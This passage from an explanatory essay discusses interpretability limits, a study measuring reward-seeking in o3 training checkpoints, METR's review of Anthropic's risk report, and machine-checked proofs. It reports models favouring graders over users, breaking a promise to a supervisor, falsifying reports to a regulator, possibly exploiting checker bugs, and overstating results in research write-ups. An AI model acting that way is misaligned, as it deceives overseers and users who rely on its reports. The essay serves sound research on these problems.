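A successful prediction does not prove that the researchers have identified the right mechanism, because several mechanisms can fit the same data. Lee and colleagues give the example of a model that translates "The doctor lost a stethoscope" into Spanish and must choose between a masculine and a feminine form. If all the doctors in the data are men and all the men are doctors, a neuron that makes the model choose the masculine form could be responding to doctors, which would be a bias, or to men, which would be correct grammar. Intervening on the neuron would have the same effect in either case. Only sentences about female doctors or men in other jobs could distinguish the two, much as the bracket experiments needed strings on which the rules disagreed.

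A feature's meaning can also change from one context to another. Lee and colleagues describe a feature linked to refusing requests, which researchers identified from a model's activity on chat-formatted text. The feature did not carry over when the model processed ordinary web pages. Huang and colleagues similarly found that many parts of Llama's activity predicted correctness on familiar inputs, but very few still did on unfamiliar ones. Those few mostly had a causal role in the answer.

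Intervening on one feature often alters several behaviours at once, and an intervention that works on one input may fail on a similar one. An intervention may even change the mechanism it is supposed to reveal, as *Schrödinger's CoT* (Kang, Musker and colleagues, 2026) found in OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B.

The researchers had the model add two three-digit numbers in writing, with steps such as "111 + 400 = 511, 511 + 30 = 541". They then changed a number that the model was about to use, for example from 511 to 611. If the model was calculating with its written numbers, the next result should have been 641. The model followed the altered number only 39.3% of the time on average across five steps, and 21.1% of the time at one of them. It seems to have mostly ignored what it had written and got the sum in some other way.

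Kang and colleagues suspected that the model ignored the altered number because it was wrong. When they let the model continue after such a change, it openly corrected the error in 44 of the 60 continuations they labelled by hand. They then repeated the test at the step with the 21.1% rate, but forced the model to use attention patterns from unaltered sums. The model followed the altered number 73.3% of the time. With patterns from other altered sums, it did so only 14.7% of the time, so forcing the attention patterns was not enough by itself to produce the effect. In unaltered sums, the model may therefore rely heavily on its written numbers, but its attention shifts away from a number that does not fit.

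This matters for the experiments that altered the numbers in a chain of thought and classed steps with little effect as decorative, because some of those steps may affect the answer as long as they are correct. But Kang and colleagues studied simple sums that the model could probably do without writing anything down, and the effect was weaker at most of the other steps. Forcing attention patterns on a model is also an intervention, so 73.3% does not directly measure what happens in an unaltered sum.

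This problem affects counterfactual simulation less than it might seem. The method also combines activity from separate runs, which could put the model into a state it would never reach by itself. But Huang and colleagues judge the method by how well it predicts whether the model's ordinary answers are right, and those answers involve no intervention. If copying the activity disturbs the model, their explanation of why the method works may be wrong, but the predictions are just as accurate.

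### Judging the two studies

Lee and colleagues propose three standards for claims about a model's internals. A claim is *falsifiable* if some test could show it to be wrong, *reproducible* if repeated analyses find the same mechanism, including when the inputs change, and *predictive* if it states in advance what the model will do. Among common methods, they rate probes as reproducible but only possibly falsifiable or predictive, and they rate studies of attention patterns as failing all three standards. These ratings are rough, since attention patterns had some success at predicting rules in the bracket experiments. The difficulty probe is also hard to call reproducible, because it gave the opposite result on a new set of problems.

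Huang and colleagues do well on falsifiability. If a certain part of the activity carries a comparison, as they claim, replacing that part should change the answer in a particular way, and it might not. They also make predictions about inputs different from those they used to find the mechanism. These predictions are more limited than the ones Lee and colleagues hope for, because the method can assess an answer only after running the model on the question. Pfungst could predict that Clever Hans would do worse as the light faded. Counterfactual simulation can flag a doubtful answer about prices in lira, but it would not have let anyone predict that lira would cause trouble. Reproducibility is the least certain of the three, since the main results come from one model with 8 billion parameters and from tasks whose mechanisms other researchers had already studied.

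The AIMO challenge tests predictions more strictly, because entrants do not see the final problems and the organisers run every entry themselves. But a method could win without any claim about a mechanism, for example by using only the model's confidence or by measuring the difficulty of the problem. Ishraq and colleagues tested whether their probe had found something that the model uses. They pushed one model's activity in the direction that the probe associates with longer chains of thought. The probe's reading rose, but the chains of thought did not get longer. They tried only one layer and one strength of push, so the model may still use this information in some other form.

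The organisers plan to report results separately for each kind of rewrite, and for already public and new problems. These comparisons could be more informative than the ranking. A method that works on reworded problems but not on impossible ones may be detecting whether a model depends on familiar wording, while one that works on impossible problems but not on reworded ones may be detecting whether the model checks the premises.

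## Right answers given to satisfy a grader

When Claude 3.5 Haiku worked backwards from the answer a user had suggested for a cosine, the attribution graph showed how it did so but not why. It can also be unclear why a model gave a correct answer. Developers train reasoning models partly by reinforcement learning, in which a *grader*, usually an automatic program, scores the model's outputs and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. A model may then answer well because the user asked for that, or because it expects a grader to reward the answer. Both motives lead to the same outputs as long as the grader rewards what the user wants.

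*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which the right answer differed from the one a grader would reward. A user asked a version of OpenAI's o3 for a random odd number, but a stray block of data in the prompt indicated that the grader would reward even numbers. The model reasoned that it should satisfy the grader and gave an even number. The researchers picked this example for its clarity, so it does not show how common such answers are.

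They define *reward-seeking* as the degree to which a model represents its grader and bases its behaviour on what it believes the grader rewards. The grader can be a program that scores answers in training, marks a test, or monitors the model in use. "Belief" here can simply mean information that the model draws on when it acts.

People often confuse reward-seeking with *reward hacking*, in which a system earns a high reward by doing something its designers did not intend. Alex Meinke, who co-wrote the study, distinguishes the two in a short post (Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*). A well-known program that learned to spin a boat in circles was reward hacking, but it had no concept of a reward. A model that could cheat on a programming task, but refrains because a grader would probably notice, is reward-seeking without reward hacking. Its code may be exactly what the user wanted,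 so inspecting it would not reveal the motive.

### Two copies with opposite beliefs

To find out whether a model follows the grader or the user, researchers have to make the two disagree. Describing the disagreement in the prompt is unreliable, because a capable model may not believe the description or may recognise a test and answer accordingly. Højmark and colleagues instead trained the models further on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles, memos and academic papers, that presented what the grader and the user each preferred as fact. The documents never showed an AI system acting on these preferences, so a model could not copy the behaviour.

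Most of the claims concerned points of programming style that don't affect how a program runs, such as whether to put single or double quotation marks around text. If the documents say that the grader rewards double quotes and the model starts using them, it may be following the grader, or it may have inferred that users like double quotes too. One model made a similar inference in early trials. The researchers had trained it to please OpenAI's leadership, then gave it documents about a European law that favoured a certain style. The model reasoned that the leadership must support the law, so it adopted the style.

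The documents in the main experiment therefore described two parties with opposite preferences, and the researchers trained two copies of each model. One copy learned that the grader rewards double quotes and users prefer single ones, and the other learned the reverse. If *R* is the share of a copy's programs that mainly use double quotes, the measure is

gap = *R*(grader: double, users: single) − *R*(grader: single, users: double)

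If the shares are 80% and 30%, for example, the gap is 50 percentage points in the grader's favour. A negative gap would mean the model follows the users. A model that ignores both parties and uses double quotes out of habit would have a gap of about zero, because the habit raises both shares equally.

For the main comparison, the researchers converted each share to log-odds, ln(*R*/(1 − *R*)), before subtracting, because a share already close to 0% or 100% has little room to move. On that scale, a rise from 50% to 73% counts about the same as a rise from 90% to 96%.

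### How o3 changed during training

Højmark and colleagues applied the method to four versions of o3 that OpenAI had saved at different stages of one reinforcement-learning run. The run was meant to improve the model's capabilities and included no safety training, so the results do not directly describe the o3 that OpenAI released. Besides the grader and the users, the documents described OpenAI's leadership, representing the developer, and a fictional European law, included as a control. The method required 36 retrained copies of each version, one for each combination of six pairs of parties, three points of style and two directions.

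Averaged over 14 coding tests, the gap in the grader's favour grew between the earliest and the latest version, whichever party the grader disagreed with. The gap between two other parties, such as the users and the leadership, changed comparatively little. The trend was strong on short Python exercises but weaker and less consistent on some longer tasks. None of the several explanations the researchers checked accounted for the trend. These included later versions having absorbed the documents better, or remembering them more often because they reasoned for longer.

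A preference about quotation marks is harmless, so a further experiment tested honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain editing tool, although it needed the tool to finish its programming task. The documents said either that the grader rewards finishing the task by any means while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty, or the reverse. The table shows how often the model broke its promise in about 300 attempts per condition.

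| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version already broke the promise at a rate close to 87% before the researchers gave it any documents, so the documents did not make it dishonest. The rate fell to 9% in the copy that learned that the grader rewards honesty, even though the same documents said that the leadership wanted the task finished. Someone who tested only that copy would have seen a model that nearly always kept its word. The early version broke its promise less often after either set of documents, perhaps because both mention honesty so much. A second test, which put the model under pressure to falsify reports to a regulator, gave a similar pattern.

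The choice was explicit in some chains of thought, but reading them would not have revealed every case. In a separate set of tests for reward-seeking, the early and late versions mentioned the grader in 30% to 32% of transcripts but took actions aimed at it in 39% to 42%. Some of those actions must have come without a mention of the grader.

### How reliable is the measure?

Nobody knows in advance whom o3 tries to please, so Højmark and colleagues first tested the method on models for which they knew the answer. They trained three copies of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, one to please the users, one the grader and one the leadership. On short Python exercises, the method identified the right party for all three. On three other tests, the copy trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader. The researchers attribute this to weak training and to the original model's own lean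 towards the grader. That explanation is plausible, but the method still did not pass every check.

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, supplied two models that it had independently trained to reward hack on programming tasks. On one point of style, the mean gap in the grader's favour was 33 points for the ordinary gpt-oss-120b and 86 for the reward-hacking version. For Kimi K2.5, it rose only from 2 to 15, which matched Redwood's impression that Kimi had picked up reward hacking less strongly. The invented documents did not mention the ways in which these models cheated, so the larger gaps suggest that the models had learned something more general than a few tricks.

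The results for o3 come from one training run of one family of models, mostly on short tasks. They also depend on the assumption, which is hard to check, that the extra training changed only the targeted beliefs. Some documents may have been more convincing than others, which could favour one party over another but would not explain why the gap grew from one version to the next.

In December 2026, an independent attempt to repeat the experiment on the open model Olmo 3 found no such effect (vigji, 2026, *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*). Reinforcement learning may therefore not always lead to reward-seeking. But Højmark and colleagues had to adjust their documents and training many times before the method worked reliably, and they warn that a null result on a new model could mean either that the model is not reward-seeking or that the set-up is poor.

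There is also evidence from inside other models. The same paper recounts that a monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity found signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the chain of thought mentioned grading. When Anthropic pushed against Claude Fable 5's internal representation of the grader, the model's behaviour changed and its reward fell, so the model was using that representation. But a model can take account of a grader without putting it ahead of the user, and we can tell which one it follows only when the two conflict.

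### Why varied training may favour reward-seeking

Anticipating the grader is useful on almost any training task. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and co-authors from Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood, sets out a mathematical framework for the pressures that make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, including reward-seeking.

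Suppose, as a simplification, that a training run consists of *N* attempts spread evenly over *k* kinds of task. A trick that works on only one kind can earn a reward in at most *N*/*k* attempts, while a strategy that works on every kind can earn one in up to *N*. With 10,000 attempts and 10 kinds of task, training can reinforce each trick up to 1,000 times. With 1,000 kinds, that limit falls to 10. The general strategy can earn a reward in all 10,000 attempts in both cases.

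An earlier toy model, *Physics of RL*, suggests that with enough variety, reasoning about rewards can prevail even if a model rarely does it before training. On logarithmic scales, the variety needed plotted against the initial frequency of such reasoning is roughly a straight line, so making the reasoning ten times rarer at the start multiplies the variety needed by a roughly constant factor.

However, doing what the user asked is also a strategy that works on every kind of task. If the grader is always right, this strategy gets as much reward as reward-seeking does, so variety alone gives no reason to expect one over the other. Reward-seeking has an advantage where the grader makes mistakes, because a model that does what the user asked may lose reward that a model following the grader would get. The argument is therefore strongest for training that is both varied and badly graded.

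This also makes reward-seeking harder to remove than most shortcuts. Højmark and colleagues mention a program that was rewarded for collecting a coin and learned to run to the right, because the coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level. Its designers can move the coin so that running right no longer earns the reward. Designers cannot do the same with a model that correctly predicts its grader, because the grader decides what earns the reward. Training such a model to stop some bad behaviour might only teach it that graders penalise that behaviour.

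### A motive that never shows

Someone who cares only about outputs can accept all of this and still object that if a model's wish to satisfy graders never changes what it does, the wish seems not to matter to anyone who uses the model. Similarly, an accountant who keeps accurate books only for fear of the auditor serves clients as well as one who loves accuracy, provided the auditor comes every year and misses nothing.

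Taken literally, the objection is right, because if two models would agree on every possible input, no user could lose by having one instead of the other. But a motive can influence behavior before it makes a visible difference. Betley (2026), in *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns*, quotes a definition on which a computation inside a model has influence to the degree that it is counterfactually responsible for the model's actions. By that standard, an accountant's fear of the auditor influences every entry in the books, even if an accountant who loved accuracy would have made the same entries. When the auditor stops coming, the fearful accountant loses the reason to be accurate, and the two sets of books start to differ.

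The o3 experiment answers the objection only because it found conditions in which behaviour changed. If the two copies of the late version had broken their promise equally often, Højmark and colleagues would have had no evidence from this test that the grader mattered. Their result establishes that a model's good behaviour in one condition can be a poor guide to its behaviour in another, but not that motives matter apart from behaviour.

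Someone who judges a model by its outputs could object that these conditions were artificial, since users don't first train a model on thousands of false documents, and the retrained copies are, strictly speaking, different models. The request for an odd number answers this objection better because it only added text to the prompt, without retraining. In ordinary use, a model could also encounter situations where it detects no grader, or where the grader rewards work that merely looks correct. Højmark and colleagues expect reward-seeking models to do worse in these situations, but they did not measure this in real use.

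More testing of the usual kind may not settle the matter, because a test also involves a grader. Pfungst avoided a similar problem by using questioners who did not know the answers. But someone testing what a model does when it expects no grading still has to assess the result, and the model may respond to signs that it will be assessed.

### METR's review of Anthropic's evidence

Companies already make public claims that depend on how far good behaviour in tests can be trusted. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that they report scores on alignment benchmarks, but that it is hard to tell whether training just taught the models to game the benchmarks. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, is among the most detailed of these claims. It assesses, among other things, the risk of catastrophic harm from *misalignment*, where a model pursues aims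 its developers did not intend. Anthropic rated this risk low, up from "very low" in its previous report, according to a blog post about the new one (*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026)).

Part of the argument is that a model is very unlikely to have severe misalignment that affects it in every context and that Anthropic has failed to notice. Anthropic bases this on its experience with earlier models, its experience with training processes designed to be adversarial, how it trained the current models, and an assessment of their alignment. Each alone supports only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Together they can support a stronger conclusion if they are independent, but they may not be. For instance, if earlier and current models passed similar tests, reward-seeking could have helped both to pass. Anthropic lists as a limitation of the report that its models may recognise evaluations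 more often than it believes.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed this part of the report in October 2026 (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low. They agreed mainly because the models' capabilities were still limited, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

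On this view, whatever the models' answers are aimed at, people can rely on the models for now largely because they lack dangerous capabilities. That reason weakens as models become more capable. It also requires evidence that those capabilities are absent, and Barez and colleagues warn that behavioural tests cannot establish this.

Jurkovic and colleagues call their review relatively lightweight. They based it only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so it assesses the company's argument without running new tests on the models. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages, but removed nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. The internal version contained examples that Anthropic left out of the public one, and these led the reviewers to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

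## Mathematical proofs that a computer can check

A proof's validity doesn't depend on why a model wrote it, even if the model did so only to earn a reward from a grader. Anyone who can follow the steps can check them without knowing who or what wrote them. Mathematics therefore offers the strongest case for judging AI by its outputs.

### How a proof checker works

A *proof checker* is a program that verifies every step of a proof written in a formal language, where each symbol has one exact meaning. A widely used one is Lean. Here is a complete theorem in Lean, with its proof:

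```lean
theorem swap_parts (P Q : Prop) (h : P ∧ Q) : Q ∧ P :=
  ⟨h.right, h.left⟩
```

The first line is the statement. *P* and *Q* stand for any two propositions, ∧ means "and", and *h* is the assumption that *P* and *Q* both hold. The claim, which comes after the last colon, is that *Q* and *P* both hold. The second line is the proof. It takes the proofs of *Q* (`h.right`) and *P* (`h.left`) from *h*, and the angle brackets join them in that order. If someone wrote `⟨h.left, h.right⟩` instead, Lean would report an error, because the first place requires a proof of *Q* and `h.left` is a proof of *P*.

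Longer proofs work the same way, but they can cite theorems from Mathlib, a large shared library. People and AI models often use automated tools to find the steps. A small program called the *kernel* then checks the finished proof, so a faulty search tool may waste time but should not get a false theorem accepted. Lean can also list the axioms, or basic assumptions, that a theorem depends on. Three are standard, and a gap in the proof shows up as an extra axiom.

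The kernel receives only the statement and the proof, so its result is the same whether a professor wrote the proof or a model guessed it. Even a proof produced by accident would be valid.

A checker also makes an unreliable model useful. If each attempt has an independent chance *p* of producing a valid proof, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

If each attempt has a 1% chance of succeeding, at least one of 300 attempts will succeed about 95% of the time. The user can discard the failures without knowing what went wrong in them.

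### Two results from 2026

In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs of points can be exactly 1 apart if we place *n* points in the plane. A row of points gives *n* − 1 pairs and a square grid about 2*n*. Erdős showed that a suitably rescaled grid does better, with a number of pairs that grows like

*n*^(1 + *C*/log log *n*)

where *C* is a constant. The extra term in the exponent shrinks towards zero as *n* grows, and Erdős conjectured that this would be true of any arrangement. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its models had disproved the conjecture. For infinitely many values of *n*, the model's proof gives arrangements with at least

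*n*^(1 + δ)

pairs, where δ is a fixed number above zero. The mathematician Will Sawin has since shown that δ can be 0.014.

The model was a general-purpose reasoning model that OpenAI was testing on a collection of Erdős's problems. OpenAI had not trained it specifically for mathematics or given it software to search through proof strategies. Erdős's grid is related to the Gaussian integers, numbers of the form *a* + *bi* where *a* and *b* are whole numbers and *i* is the square root of −1. The model replaced the Gaussian integers with more complicated number systems whose symmetries create many more pairs at distance 1.

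Outside mathematicians checked the proof and wrote a companion paper explaining it. OpenAI released only a rewritten summary of the chain of thought, but the mathematicians could judge the proof without the original.

Anthropic's result, published on 2 December 2026, also passed formal checking. It concerns *operators*, rules that transform the vectors in a space while respecting addition and scaling. A subspace *M* is *invariant* under an operator *T* if *T* never moves a vector out of it:

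*T*(*M*) ⊆ *M*

In a complex space with a finite number of dimensions, every operator has an invariant line, which helps mathematicians break the operator down into simpler parts. The invariant subspace problem is whether every bounded operator on a separable, infinite-dimensional complex Hilbert space has a closed invariant subspace other than zero and the whole space. An operator is bounded if there is a cap on how much it stretches vectors, and a subspace is closed if it contains the limits of its convergent sequences.

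Anthropic's five-page paper, signed by Claude, shows that the answer is no by constructing an operator with no such subspace. Matemáticas y sus fronteras' *¿Ha resuelto una inteligencia artificial el problema del subespacio invariante?* (2026) explains that the operator is a limit of operators built from ever larger finite-dimensional spaces. An internal research model found the proof on 14 November. It drew on a construction from an OpenAI result on a related but easier problem, and found a different way to connect the construction's blocks. Anthropic's researchers then confirmed the argument and worked with Claude to improve the writing.

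Anthropic also published a version of the proof in Lean. Antipov (2026) reports in *5 страниц против столетия исследований* that two further checkers, con-leche and con-ron, accepted the main theorems. *GCY's audit of Anthropic's claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) describes an independent rebuild that passed three checkers written in different programming languages. The proof used only Lean's three standard axioms.

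The history of this problem shows why a proof needs checking even when its author has a strong reputation. In 2013 Carl Cowen and Eva Gallardo announced a proof that the answer was yes, but a gap came to light within days and they withdrew it. Per Enflo, who helped settle the problem for the broader class of Banach spaces in the 1980s, also concluded that the answer for Hilbert spaces was yes in *On the Invariant Subspace Problem in Hilbert Spaces* (2023). His conclusion contradicts Claude's, and only Claude's has a machine-checked proof.

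### Discovery and justification

Duede (2022), in *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery*, gives the general form of the argument. A neural network is opaque in the sense that people can inspect every parameter but usually cannot say what rules it follows. Duede applies a distinction from the philosophy of science between the *context of discovery*, in which people come up with an idea, and the *context of justification*, in which they give reasons to accept it. Opacity is a problem when a network's output is the finding and needs justification, but it does little harm when the output only suggests an idea that people then justify by other means.

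One of Duede's examples comes from the mathematics of knots. Researchers suspected a connection between knots' geometric properties and their algebraic ones. They trained a network to predict an algebraic property, the signature σ, from geometric measurements. It was right about 78% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing, which suggested that a connection existed. Three of the measurements contributed most to its accuracy. The researchers used them to define a quantity called the slope and to formulate a conjecture. After finding counterexamples, they revised it into a theorem that they could prove, which holds for every hyperbolic knot *K*:

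|2σ(*K*) − slope(*K*)| ≤ *c* · vol(*K*) / inj(*K*)³

Here vol and inj are further geometric measurements and *c* is a constant. The proof does not depend on the network, so the theorem would hold even if the network had relied on a shortcut.

The argument also applies where proof is impossible. Another network predicted the locations of earthquake aftershocks with an AUC of 0.85, compared with 0.583 for the best existing theory. Researchers found that three known physical quantities explained nearly all the variation in its predictions, and used them to improve the theory. Duede argues that the improved theory is justified by its fit with physical principles and its success in predicting aftershocks, whether or not the network represents those quantities.

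Language models that write proofs go further than the networks in these examples, because their output is the finding itself. But the proof also contains the reasons for accepting the finding, and people can assess those reasons without understanding the model.

Melanie Mitchell compared reasoning models to AlphaFold, Google's system for predicting protein structures, in her interview with Quanta Magazine. She said AlphaFold relies on complex statistical associations that nobody knows, but it seems to work. In the same article, Sébastien Bubeck argued that it is "more interesting and more productive" to discuss what models can do than to discount their achievements because of how they work. He is right about checked proofs, because Erdős's problem would remain solved even if someone showed that OpenAI's model only recombined patterns from its training data.

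AlphaFold is a less clear case, and Duede cites protein folding as an example where opacity does matter. If an experiment confirms a predicted structure, biologists can accept it without knowing how AlphaFold arrived at it. If they use an unconfirmed prediction, they depend on AlphaFold's past accuracy, which may not carry over to an unfamiliar kind of protein.

### Is it the right theorem?

Lean checks whether a proof establishes a formal statement, but people have to decide whether that statement expresses what they meant to prove. For instance, Lean accepts a proof that 2 − 3 = 0 because it treats 2 and 3 as natural numbers by default, and its subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero.

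Formal statements of the invariant subspace problem can go wrong in similar ways. Google DeepMind's *Invariant Subspace Problem*, which formally states the conjecture that the answer is yes, requires the space to have at least two dimensions. Without this condition, a one-dimensional space would be a trivial counterexample, because its only subspaces are zero and itself.

The word "closed" is also essential. For any nonzero vector *x*, the finite combinations of *x*, *T*(*x*), *T*(*T*(*x*)) and so on form an invariant subspace, because *T* turns each combination into another one. In an infinite-dimensional Hilbert space, this subspace can never fill the whole space. So without the requirement that the subspace be closed, every operator has an invariant subspace. When Go Check Yourself removed that condition from Anthropic's formal statement, Lean correctly rejected the proof. The auditors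 also expanded all the definitions in the statement to confirm that it was about Hilbert spaces.

Matemáticas y sus fronteras notes that no machine checks whether the Lean statement matches the paper. Anthropic lists some differences, such as a factor of two in one estimate and a different kind of limit in the construction. These affect how the theorem is proved rather than what it states, so the formal check supports the result but does not cover every line of the paper. Comparing statements is still much less work than checking a proof, and a program can sometimes help. After Claude agents wrote a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, Anthropic used a program to confirm that their statement matched the one already in Mathlib.

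Checking software can also have bugs. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes one that made Lean accept a nonsensical proof of the theorem. Lean can settle some steps by running compiled code. For a piece of text at an impossibly distant position, the compiled code returned the whole text, while Lean's logical definition gave an empty one. Together, these results implied that an empty text equals a non-empty one, a contradiction from which anything can be proved. The kernel was not at fault, and the list of axioms included an extra one that showed the proof used compiled code.

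The origin of a proof may matter here. A mathematician who makes an honest mistake is unlikely to hit on such a bug, but a model trained to get proofs past Lean might learn to exploit it, as other models have exploited flaws in their graders. Trail of Bits found the bug while using GPT-5.6 to review code. The best response is to make the check stricter by inspecting the axioms and running several independent checkers, which doesn't require working out what the model was trying to do.

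### The next problem

A valid proof shows that a model solved one problem, but not how often it would solve others. Mathematicians who want to know whether a model is likely to solve their own problem need to see its failures as well as its successes, or to have some idea of how it works.

Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* reports that the model disproved Erdős's conjecture using known mathematical tools, although their use on this problem appears to be new. Jacob Tsimerman, who contributed to the companion paper, said that AI systems can try all known methods and persist longer than people "without getting overwhelmed". Several experts thought that proving Erdős right would have been mathematically richer, because such proofs usually need entirely new insights.

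This suggests that models may do best on problems that can be solved with a long and unusual combination of known methods. Claude's reuse of an OpenAI construction fits this pattern, though two successes are not enough to establish it. If we extend Bubeck's question about what models can do to problems they have not yet tried, we also have to ask how they do it.

### Understanding a proof

People want more from a proof than assurance that a theorem is true. In the companion paper to the unit distance result, the mathematician Thomas Bloom asks whether the proof "taught us something new about the problem", and OpenAI quotes his answer as "a moderated yes". The proof showed that deep number theory has more to contribute to such questions than mathematicians had suspected. Similarly, the mathematician Cătălin Badea has published a step-by-step explanation of Claude's operator.

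Other proofs are harder to learn from. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He’s Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude* that the proof took up more than 250,000 pages, and that Alpöge had by then released millions of lines of Lean but no written paper. Reading the proof at 100 pages a day would take almost seven years. Poor writing can also be an obstacle. Quanta Magazine reports that the mathematician Mohammed Abouzaid called another of Alpöge's papers with Claude, which is nearly 100 pages long, "so poorly written".

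A proof checker cannot test whether anyone understands a result. A journal or conference could test this by requiring authors to explain their work, for instance on video. A bad explanation would suggest that the authors did not understand their proof, but it would not make the theorem false.

### Fields with no checker

Most research has no tool like Lean to check its results. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* notes that many evaluations have found AI agents making progress on tasks where success is easy to verify, but that such tasks are only a narrow part of AI research.

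*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a broader test by the research group Epoch AI. Agents had to invent a training technique that improved a model as much as one recently published by human researchers, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The agents ran experiments using thousands of dollars' worth of computing time. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, which had never seen the human technique, achieved 15% and 2% of its gain, respectively, but overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew of the human technique, so their scores are weaker evidence that they can invent one.

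Epoch AI could detect the exaggeration because it could measure the gain and compare it with a known result. A reader with only the write-up would have had to repeat the experiments or inspect the code and data. The same applies to much professional work, where people have to judge quality for themselves. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees.

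Mitchell told Quanta Magazine that people want "the right answer for the right reason" so that they can trust AI systems. The reason matters most when nobody can check the answer directly. Scientists describe their methods partly so that readers can judge a finding without repeating the work, but a model's description helps little if it exaggerates what the model found.
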